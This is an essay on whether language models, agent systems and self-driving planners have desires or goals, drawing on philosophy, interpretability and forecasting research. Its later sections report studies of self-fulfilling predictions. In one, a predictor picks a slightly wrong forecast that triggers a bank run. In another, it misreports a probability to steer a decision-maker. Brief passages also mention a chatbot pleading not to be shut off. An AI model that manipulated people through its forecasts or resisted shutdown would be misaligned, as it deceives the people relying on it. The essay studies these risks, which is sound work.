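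On a strict reading, the account implies that most deployed chatbots want nothing. But it also seems to imply that a woman whose brain stopped learning for an afternoon would want nothing that afternoon, even though she would presumably still go and get lunch. It is more plausible that a desire can persist after the learning that produced it has stopped. The test would then be whether reward made the system pursue an outcome it represents, and whether that representation still guides its behavior.

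Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure instead. On the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to enjoy it when it seems to be the case, so a machine without experiences would probably have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that desires with a feeling attached are quite distinct from goals, and that many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, evidence that a machine has a goal doesn't show that it has a desire that involves feeling.

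### Wanting something without valuing it

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) distinguishes what moves a person from what the person values. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but doesn't think that doing so would be even slightly worthwhile. For Watson, people's values are what they rely on when they judge what would be best to do, all things considered. An endorsed value differs from a desire in this sense.

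Harry Frankfurt had earlier drawn a similar distinction using desires about desires. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and he saw no reason why it should represent the person's own view.

To apply the distinction to a machine, we need a conflict, such as the earlier one between a model's lean toward short lists and its judgement about which task is more useful. If the judgement never changes what the model picks, the model may have learned to write judgements and choices that are unrelated. People also act against their better judgement, so one such choice doesn't prove much, but a judgement that never affects anything is hard to count as a value.

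### Knowing about the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has robust dispositions to act. On most theories, having beliefs and desires requires some combination of both.

They conclude that the evidence for representation is quite strong. Their main example is a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes' error rate was only 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one experiment the researchers left out all the training games that began with one of them.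 The network played just as well after that opening as after the others.

This network evidently kept track of the board and did not just repeat lists it had seen. But nothing in these results shows that it tried to win. A system could represent its surroundings in great detail and have no desires about them.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. One version of ChatGPT offered more generous splits after playing the responder. Coding agents are more impressive, because they break a task into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work.

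Goldstein and Levinstein also list reasons to doubt that such agents have desires. The user sets the agent's goals, and a session usually starts without memory of earlier ones. Pretraining, later training and prompts may push the agent in different directions, with no overriding goal. The point about users seems weak, since an employee can want to finish a job that her manager gave her. Whether an agent remembers earlier sessions depends on how people build it, and some agents do.

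They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see all its behaviour as serving one goal. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem you asked for yesterday. This reply allows for desires, but each would belong to a single conversation, so evidence from one conversation would tell us little about the next. Another reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers. Almost any answer could fit such a goal, so this reply is only useful if someone specifies in advance what the model should do to please a given user.

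### Learning what an action leads to

The philosopher Patrick Butlin approaches the problem through a system's history. His *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. On that theory, a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if the bird has learned to peck whenever its visual system is in a certain state, and learned this partly because that state correlates with red pellets.

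Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak, because the image classifier AlexNet also meets them. AlexNet learned to output "panda" when its internal activity was typical of pictures of pandas. It has a function, as a heart does, but it isn't pursuing anything. Its training was supervised, meaning it received the correct label after each picture, and its answer didn't affect which picture came next.

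In reinforcement learning, a system's action affects what it faces next, and the feedback is only a score. To do well, the system often has to take an action that earns nothing now but leads somewhere better. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, written Q(s, a). After every action, it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

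error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose a small game has two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives nothing but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest gives 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. The first time the system opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it takes the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for that door rises to 2.25, which is more than the 1 point from the left door. The system now takes the right door because of what it leads to, even though the door has never given any points itself.

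By Butlin's criterion, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes. The system can stop learning afterwards and still be an agent, since the earlier learning explains what it does.

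Butlin's most disputable claim is about copies. Someone could record everything the system in the game does and use supervised learning to train another system to do the same. The copy would also take the right door, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to where the door led. On this view, two systems could behave identically now and differ in agency because of their past, which makes it hard to find out whether a machine has goals by examining it as it is today. A base model resembles the copy, since it learned from text by people who did have goals.

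In 2022, Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs during that training never affect their later inputs. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides comparing his work with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, he now treats a basic chatbot as a borderline case. It can learn from its prompt, and whether it is an agent depends on how systematic that learning is. He counts a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning as an agent, because the training selects the early words of a reply partly for what they lead to. He qualifies this because the training scores each reply separately, not the whole conversation. He has no doubt that Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to do better, is an agent.

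### The party in Smallville

Being an agent may not be enough to have desires, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agent systems do have them. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The town has 25 characters, all run by a version of GPT-3.5. Software saves each character's observations to a file, and regularly has the network draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. The character can revise the plan if something comes up.

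One character, Isabella, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited people and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that this pattern is hard to explain without mentioning the party. She therefore has a desire on both a dispositional account and Dennett's. She also has one on Jerry Fodor's account, where a desire is an internal representation with the right causal powers. Her representation is an English sentence in a text file, and it affects what she does.

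Park and colleagues reported that five of the twelve characters invited to a party in their simulation turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, four had said they were interested but made no plan to go. So a character could say it wanted something and still not act on it, even in a system built to turn goals into plans.

Butlin accepts that the Smallville characters are agents and that they represent goals. He denies that this gives them desires, partly because of Radioman, whose urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, a process whose job is to find actions that serve it. The system must also acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together, as when people drop an ambition that keeps frustrating their others. The characters fail the second condition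 because the designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

These conditions describe human ambitions quite well, but they may be too strict for desire in general. People don't become thirsty by reflecting on how thirst fits with their other goals. Butlin would probably accept this, since he argues in one paper that hunger is a drive and not a desire. By that standard, a thirsty animal digging for water might have no desire for it. The dispute about Isabella is therefore partly about what "desire" means, since she could have a state that makes her act to bring about the party without having a desire in Butlin's stricter sense.

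Agency can also be described along several dimensions instead of by a single threshold. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) uses five: how far a system is directed at goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. Connecting a chatbot to a file system, for example, lets it affect the world more directly without necessarily changing its goals. Such a profile is a better description than "agent" or "not an agent", but it leaves open how high a system has to score before it wants something.

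### Network, character or agent system

The same network writes all 25 characters, but only Isabella set out to hold a party, so it would be strange to say the network wanted one. If there is a desire here, it might belong to the character, to the agent system with its files, or to some more general state of the network.

The pseudonymous writer janus attributes desires to the characters a language model produces rather than to the model itself. *Simulators* (2022) compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern creatures that want things but don't want anything themselves. In the same way, a model can continue a text about a saint or a murderer without sharing the aims of either. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an essay in the same tradition, gives a reason to think that predictors lack aims of their own. A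 system that has to take thousands of steps in a game before it earns a reward must learn to take intermediate steps toward that reward, whereas a predictor is scored immediately and has no apparent incentive to do so.

That reason applies mainly to base models. Reinforcement learning can reward a long series of actions for its outcome, usually with the model in one particular role. A post-trained network is clearly biased towards the assistant, whereas physics isn't biased towards any of the creatures it governs. The comparison with physics also makes simulated desires sound more harmless than they are, since a simulated saboteur with access to real files can delete them.

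In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds prefer to describe what chatbots do as role play. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says "I've thought of something" need not have picked an object, as a person usually would have. If you ask for the answer and then generate that reply again, you may get a different object each time, all of them consistent with the earlier answers. They conclude that the model keeps open a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. On this view, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is playing a character who would plead.

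Role play normally needs an actor, though. Someone playing Macbeth doesn't want the crown, but she does want to give a good performance. If the network is like her, it has a desire, though not the character's. If nothing in it corresponds to the actor's wish to perform, then "role play" is a metaphor, and using it can't show that the character's desires are pretended. The idea also fits short-lived characters better than the assistant, because someone who acts like a helpful colleague every day, whoever is watching, is a helpful colleague.

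David Chalmers similarly argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that a model can realise a persona instead of merely pretending to be one. To avoid assuming that models have minds, he speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as showing beliefs and desires. He thinks the model itself is a poor candidate for having them because it takes part in a huge number of conversations at once, often as different characters. A particular computer is no better, since a conversation can move between machines and a machine can serve many users. Chalmers favours something tied to a single conversation, such as a virtual instance, which is roughly the model as it runs in that conversation.

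Quasi-desires are easy to have, for the same reason that Dennett's desires are. The table of fruit preferences might have a few. One conversation can also contain more than one character, for instance if the user asks the assistant to play a villain halfway through. Another paper on Butlin's PhilPeople page therefore considers two alternatives to treating the virtual instance as the mind. The mind might instead be the persona as it appears in one instance, or the persona that a model can produce across many. An "evil" persona ranks tasks differently from the assistant, though they share a network, and this is some reason to take these alternatives seriously.

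According to the slides, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a requirement that bears on whether a persona could have desires. Under it, something has no mind if its every action is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that action. This excludes a puppet, because the puppeteer decides each movement. It would also exclude Isabella if the network had beliefs about what she would do and wanted her to do it. But if the network only predicts, it has no such wants, and the requirement doesn't exclude her. The claim that a predictor wants nothing therefore makes it easier to hold that the characters it writes have desires of their own.

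*Desire homuncularism* raises a further objection to the idea that agent systems have desires. It compares a stereotypical corporation, which still aims at profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals grow out of what its members want and so shift as members come and go. The essay argues that a genuine mind has to be like the club. Isabella is more like the corporation, because her goal is stored in a file and would stay there if someone replaced GPT-3.5 with another network. But the essay seems to require a lot of a desire, since a person's wish to pass an exam doesn't obviously grow out of anything her neurons want.

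A practical way to find out what has a desire is to see what we must change to remove it. If deleting a line from the goal file is enough, the desire depended on the agent system. If the desire disappears when the prompt calls for another character, it belonged to the persona. If only further training removes it, the network itself is the best candidate for having it.

We can apply the following tests to any of the three.

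| Test | What to do | What counts as passing | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Reword the question, swap the options, start a new conversation | The same outcome wins each time | Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability |
| Effect on action | Let the system do something about the outcome, not just describe it | It acts to bring the outcome about | The Humean theory; dispositional accounts |
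| Response to changed means | Block the usual route, or move the thing it is after | It takes another route, and stops once it succeeds | Stalnaker's definition; Butlin's criterion is related, but concerns how the system learned |
| Internal cause | Find the state that represents the outcome, and alter it | The behaviour changes to match | Fodor's and other realist accounts |
| Self-endorsement | Set what it judges best against what it tends to do | The judgement changes the choice, including in new cases | Watson's distinction |

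## How planners and driving systems choose, compared with a language model

A self-driving car's motion planner is the software that decides how the car should move over the next few seconds. In a traditional planner, engineers have written down what the car should avoid and how much each thing matters, so finding the state behind a choice and changing it can be as easy as editing a line of code. This is hard in a language model, whose network contains billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. That difference makes planners a useful comparison, although some newer driving systems work much more like language models.

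### A car behind a stopped van

Suppose a delivery van has stopped and is blocking the lane. The planner generates several trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point along it. For each one, it predicts the consequences, such as how much time the car will lose and how close it will come to other road users. A cost function then combines the predictions for each trajectory into a single number. The car starts to follow the trajectory with the lowest number, and a fraction of a second later the planner repeats the process with new sensor readings.

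If the planner considers waiting, passing slowly and passing fast, its cost function might be

total = (1 × delay) + (risk weight × risk) + (1 × discomfort)

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Risk | Discomfort | Total with risk weight 2 | Total with risk weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Pass slowly | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Pass fast | 1 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 30 |

With a risk weight of 2, passing the van slowly has the lowest total, so the car does that. If an engineer raises the weight to 5, the car waits. The choice switches at a weight of 3, where waiting and passing slowly both total 11. Passing fast never has the single lowest total, because it adds as much in discomfort as it saves in delay.

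The risk column doesn't show how uncertain the outcomes are. The van may be blocking the view of an oncoming car, for example, and a risk of 2 could stand for a 1% chance of a crash that counts as 200. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects for this reason to discussing self-driving cars in terms of the trolley problem, where someone makes a single choice and knows exactly what will follow. A real car makes a long series of choices without seeing everything, and each choice has to allow for later ones. She cites a 2015 planner by Cunningham and colleagues that estimated when to pass a slower vehicle, taking into account the rider's comfort and how quickly the car would reach its goal.

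The planner can adapt because it repeats the calculation. If the van's driver comes back and starts the engine, the predicted delay from waiting might drop from 10 to 3. The total for waiting would then be only 4, so the car would stay where it is, even though the weights haven't changed.

The planner has a preference ordering as well as a selection criterion, because its totals are ordinary numbers, which can't form a cycle like the one in the fruit table. It also comes close to having a motivating desire, since it changes what it does when the best way to keep the total low changes. It has no endorsed value, because no part of it evaluates whether 2 is the right weight for risk.

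### Whose values the cost function holds

The engineers did consider the weight, so it is natural to call the values theirs. Roff thinks it is absurd to assign the car a moral obligation not to kill anyone, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

That seems right about responsibility, but being responsible for a value is different from having it. The engineer who set the risk weight to 5 may drive recklessly herself, and may have chosen the number because a regulator insisted. The cost function also applies in situations she never thought about. If the cost of delay stops rising at 10, the car could wait for an hour behind a parked van, even though the engineer would want it to pass. The cost function would then explain the car's behaviour better than her wishes do.

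It also doesn't matter much that the car got its costs from someone else, since we count thirst and table manners as our own even though they came from evolution and our parents. A better reason to deny that the car holds the value is that an engineer can cut the weight from 5 to 2 and nothing in the car will register a loss, whereas a person would probably object to a plan to make her care less about safety. The ranking of trajectories therefore belongs to the car in the sense that the car acts on it, but if anyone endorses the ranking, the engineers do.

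### A car that copies drivers

Engineers can also train a network to imitate people, without a cost function. Suppose a log records how 100 drivers responded to a stopped van in similar circumstances. Thirty waited, 60 passed slowly and 10 passed fast. A policy that imitates them perfectly gives these manoeuvres probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%.

This policy has no risk weight that an engineer could raise to make the car more cautious. She could lower the temperature, but that favours whatever was most common. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of passing slowly to 78% and lowers the probability of waiting to 20%. For more caution, she would have to change the data, train the network further or add a separate check.

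The 60% doesn't measure how strongly any driver preferred to pass slowly. All 100 drivers may have had firm habits, with some always waiting and others never waiting. The policy reproduces the mixture, so it might wait behind one van and rush past the next, which perhaps no driver in the log would have done.

The planner and the imitator both compute a number for each option. The planner bases its number on what would happen if the car took that option, while the imitator uses how often people took it. A base model's probabilities are like the imitator's numbers. The imitator's behavior still reflects the drivers' concerns. Few people pass fast when they can see a cyclist, so the imitator will rarely do it either, and to an observer it can look as though it were weighing the risk.

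Pure copying works badly on the road. A small error takes the car slightly off the path that people drove, where the recorded drives contain few examples to copy, so the errors tend to grow. In 2021 the engineer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, described how his company, comma.ai, dealt with this. It trained part of its network without a reward function, in a simulator that could start the car away from the human driver's path but still used that path as the right answer. The other cars in the simulator repeated their recorded movements, whatever the trained car did. A network trained this way can learn to steer back into its lane, but it can't learn that edging out may make an oncoming driver slow down.

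### Trajectories as tokens

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, models traffic the way a language model models text. Each token describes half a second of a road user's movement, so 16 tokens cover eight seconds. A token combines one of 13 values in each of two directions, which gives a vocabulary of 169 tokens. The network gives every token a probability through a softmax, as a language model does. It draws a token for each road user it is modelling, then uses all of those draws to work out the probabilities for the next ones. Training raises the probability of the movements that real road users made.

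In one scene, MotionLM's most probable forecast has a turning vehicle yield to a cyclist, and its second most probable has the vehicle turn before the cyclist arrives. A planner could use such forecasts to predict the consequences of a trajectory, by fixing that trajectory for its own car and letting MotionLM generate everyone else's response. If the planner instead sent the tokens MotionLM generated for the car to the steering and brakes, MotionLM would be driving. The same network can therefore be used as a predictor or a controller.

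Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a language model in roughly this way in *EMMA*. They trained Google's Gemini further on driving logs to make a system, also called EMMA, that takes in camera images, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions. It writes the car's future positions as ordinary text, one token at a time, and other software converts them into acceleration and turning. The only correct answers it needs in training for this task are the positions the car went to next. Hwang and colleagues present EMMA as research, and say the obstacles to using it on the road include its heavy computing needs and its inability to use laser or radar sensors.

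EMMA can also write out a rationale that ends in a decision, such as to keep its current low speed. In the training data, an algorithm worked out each "decision" from the path the car went on to take. Training with rationales improved the planning, but writing the rationale before the path rather than after it made no significant difference. The stated decision to keep a low speed therefore isn't good evidence that a decision came first and determined the path.

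Later systems follow the same approach. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a network that predicts the next motion token for every road user in a scene and builds whole trajectories step by step. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, found that larger models of this general type forecast better and also drove better in closed-loop tests, where a car's own actions affect what happens next.

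Waymo's cars combine prediction with other methods. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component of its main model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The company then trains its driving models by reinforcement learning in simulation, using rewards and penalties. A separate onboard program checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this program applies physical limits and traffic law, and that another system, the Critic, looks for unsafe, illegal, jerky or uncomfortable driving.

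Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that such systems don't meet its safety standard on their own, though Axios points out that stricter standards would also favour Waymo. In either design, there may be no single number, like the risk weight, that an engineer could identify as what determines the car's choices. In Waymo's cars, the selection criterion depends on what the network learned from drivers, how rewards changed the network, and what the final check rejects.

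### If the actions had different effects

Since predictors can drive, we need another way to tell which systems act to bring about an outcome. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose asking whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this test.

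The main example is a mouse on ice. It can set off to the left or the right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Setting off to the right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and setting off to the left only 30%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the opposite way three times out of four, a mouse that knows this should set off to the left to slide to the right. If it does, its choice depends on where its movements take it.

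A further experiment could make the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on as the room got colder. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the policy it produces generally doesn't once training is over. Butlin would still call such a policy an agent because of how it learned.

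The planner can pass this test without retraining if it receives information about the change. On an icy road, the predicted risk of passing slowly might rise from 2 to 4. With the original risk weight of 2, the total penalty for that manoeuvre is now 13, so the car waits. But if its predictions are still based on dry tarmac, the planner will carry on as before, much as the thermostat does.

The imitator will also slow down on ice if the logged drivers did and the network can detect the ice. A fairer test uses a change that none of those drivers faced, such as a fault that reverses the steering. The imitator will keep producing the steering commands that used to take the car round a van, which now turn it the wrong way. If people learned to drive with the fault and engineers trained the network on the new logs, it would steer correctly, but only by copying drivers who had adapted to the fault.

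A base model has even less to adapt to, because nothing it outputs during pretraining affects what it sees next. Suppose that every time the finished model printed "A", a light came on in someone's kitchen. The light would have no effect on the model's outputs, and more pretraining on the same documents wouldn't change that. A prompt could still describe a woman who discovers that two light switches have changed places. A good predictor would probably have her try the other switch. The character would then be adapting to the change, even though the network is only continuing a story.

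In an agent system, the same ability affects real things. Two of a refund agent's commands might get swapped, so that the one for looking up an order emails the customer instead. If the agent responds to this result by trying the other command, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. The network's weights haven't changed, but its input text now includes the unexpected result.

This is a new policy if "policy" means what the agent system does when it needs to look up an order, but not if it means the network's rule for continuing any text. The planner on ice raises the same problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a similar problem, because what it identifies as a decision depends on which variables the researcher includes. Defining the policy as what the agent system does is more useful in practice, because it lets us predict what the system will do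 when someone obstructs it.

Cutting the link to the goal, as with the cheese, may reveal more about an agent system than changing its commands. Suppose a coding agent has worked around a broken program for running tests, and we then tell it that nobody needs the software any more. If it stops, it was probably trying to get the tests to pass only because someone had asked for working software. If it keeps trying, passing the tests may have become an aim in its own right, or the agent may just be bad at noticing that a task has ended. We would need several versions of the experiment to distinguish these explanations.

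### Looking ahead to a rhyme

A planner predicts consequences before it acts, and there is some evidence that language models also look ahead, even without writing out any reasoning. The best-known example comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can link to a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

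*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this sort of planning into two stages. In the first, a representation of the rhyme appears by the end of the first line. In the second, the words in the middle of the next line help to reach that rhyme. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal activity. The probes worked best at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and the signal at the line break emerged only as models got larger. The signal at the last word is expected, since that word determines the rhyme. Probes alone can't show that the model uses the information they find.

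*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced how the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-3 rhymes "laid" with "stayed". Halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of the line become active. They cause the network to retrieve features for words that rhyme with "-ayed" from the end of the first line, and these stay active until the network outputs a rhyming word. This involves less lookahead than choosing "rabbit" in advance, because the network could keep track of the sound and select a word only when the rhyme is due.

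The strongest evidence against planning comes from small models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) intervened on activity at the line break in open models over 8,640 composed lines and found no effect on the rhyme. These models seem to choose their rhyme when they reach it. They are probably hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result doesn't contradict the original study. Even that study found features for a planned word in only about half of its poems. The small-model result is harder to reconcile with *What's the plan?*, which included models just as small.

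All of this concerns rhyme, which may be a special case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) argues that rhyming text is common enough in training data that networks develop separate features for groups of rhymes. Its search found no comparable clusters of features for types of code or for cooking, so this method can't locate plans in those areas. Models may well plan when they write code, but these experiments can't detect it.

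Larger models may plan their rhymes, though. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model found another way to rhyme, a little like a thirsty animal walking round a fence to reach water. This is probably the best reason to think that the model wanted to rhyme, but prediction explains it too. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a system that predicts poems one word at a time will do better if it works out how the line will end. Similarly, MotionLM forecasts a car's movements for eight seconds without having a goal of getting the car anywhere.

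The planner can't decide whether the car waits or passes from predictions alone. It also needs a cost function, which ranks the predicted outcomes by something other than how likely they are. The rhyme experiments show a network steering toward a particular word, but a rhyme is also what usually comes next in a couplet, so they don't show whether the network favors the rhyme for any reason besides its likelihood. A better test would check, for instance, whether a model still steers toward a rhyme in a text where rhymes are unlikely and nobody has asked for one.

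## What next-token training rewards

A network would favour a rhyme for a reason other than its likelihood only if training had given it that reason, on purpose or by accident. Pretraining scores a network only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. People think a predictor wants nothing largely because of how this score works.

### The cost of a wrong probability

The score at each position in a training document is a loss, so lower is better:

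loss = −ln P(actual next token)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.01 gives 4.605, in units called nats. The average loss over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

Suppose the same context appears many times in the training text, followed by X 70% of the time and by Y the other 30%. A network that assigns probability p to X and 1 − p to Y has an average loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

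| Probability given to X | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

Expected loss is lowest at exactly 0.7. Raising the probability of X from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.35 nats whenever X comes next, but raises it by 3.4 whenever Y does. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that this loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, which is "strictly proper". Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes.

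The individual training steps produce the same result. If p is the model's probability for X, a step raises X's logit in proportion to 1 − p when X comes next and lowers it in proportion to p when Y comes next. If X comes next in 70 of 100 occurrences and p is 0.7, the 70 increases of 0.3 and the 30 decreases of 0.7 each total 21, so the probability stays the same. If p is 0.99 instead, the increases total 0.7 and the decreases total 29.7, so the probability falls.

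The loss therefore penalises a network for giving X a higher probability than its actual frequency, even if the extra comes from something like fondness for X. The network still has to match the preferences of the people who wrote the text, since these affect how often X occurs. The correction is also imperfect, because most long contexts occur only once and the network has to generalise from similar ones.

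### Text that already exists

During ordinary pretraining, a network's outputs don't affect the text it sees next. If an old newspaper printed "The match was drawn" and the network gives "abandoned" a probability of 90% after "was", its loss will be higher than if it had favoured "drawn", but the next word it sees will still be "drawn".

When the document is fixed, a network can't change what comes next, so training doesn't reward it for making the world more predictable. If it could change what comes next, training might reward this, because some text is easier to predict. In the 70/30 case, no forecast can get the average loss below 0.611. If X came next 99% of the time, the best forecast's average loss would be only 0.056. A network that could make X come next that often could therefore cut its loss by about 90%, and training might reinforce whatever it did to achieve that.

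Pretraining can reward preparation, such as working out a rhyme early, because reducing the loss on a later token also involves adjusting the computations at earlier positions. But during training, the network is preparing to predict words that a poet has already chosen.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast that people act on can change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. People's reactions can also make a forecast less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which families discover that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a student will do. If they buy books for that reason, the number of books may become a worse predictor of the student's performance.

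Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper prints a probability of p, the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Putting some forecasts into this formula gives the following results.

| Printed forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average loss (nats) |
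|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are each accurate once readers have reacted to them. But a forecast of about 97% has the lowest loss, even though it is slightly wrong and makes a run very likely. An AI that chose forecasts only for their expected score would therefore ruin the bank, when it could have given an accurate forecast of 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

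Ordinary training doesn't pick forecasts in this way. Suppose the newspaper retrains its AI each month to match what happened after the previous month's forecasts. Each round fits data that already exist, as pretraining does. If the first forecast is 55%, later ones drift down to 10%, and if it is 65%, they drift up to 90%. The forecasts become self-fulfilling, although no round of training rewarded the AI for influencing readers.

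Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about this worry. A company builds a machine that can forecast almost anything, and people argue about whether it will start making its forecasts come true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen unintentionally. A network might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies might favour predictors that happen to nudge events in a predictable direction. Or a network trained only on historical data might generalise unexpectedly once it has information that people will act on its forecasts.

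Asking for a separate forecast for each option doesn't remove the problem. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, a decision-maker chooses between an option with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. If the predictor reports both probabilities accurately, she takes the better option and the predictor's expected loss is 0.693. If it falsely puts the better option at 20% and reports the other accurately, she takes the other one and its expected loss falls to 0.562. The false forecast is never checked, because she doesn't take that option. Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other, so that none of them gains by steering her to an option that is easier to predict. In experiments in a toy environment, this removed manipulation that the predictors had already learned.

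### When the training text includes model output

Language models do influence text once people use them. The models' output ends up on web pages, and developers may train later models on those pages. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this kind of feedback loop for predictive models in general.

If the first model learns the right frequencies in the earlier 70/30 case but people run it at temperature 0.5, it writes X about 84% of the time. If half of the next model's training text comes from people and half from the first model, X follows in 77% of cases, which is the frequency the next model learns. Repeating the process with that model's output gives 81%. The text becomes more predictable, although each model only learned to match its training data.

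Autocomplete makes the loop much shorter. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, a researcher, says that the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data collected from its users. If such training rewarded a model for predicting the code that ended up in the file, any suggestion a programmer accepted out of laziness would count as correct.

Models can similarly come to behave the way their training text says AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behavior. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

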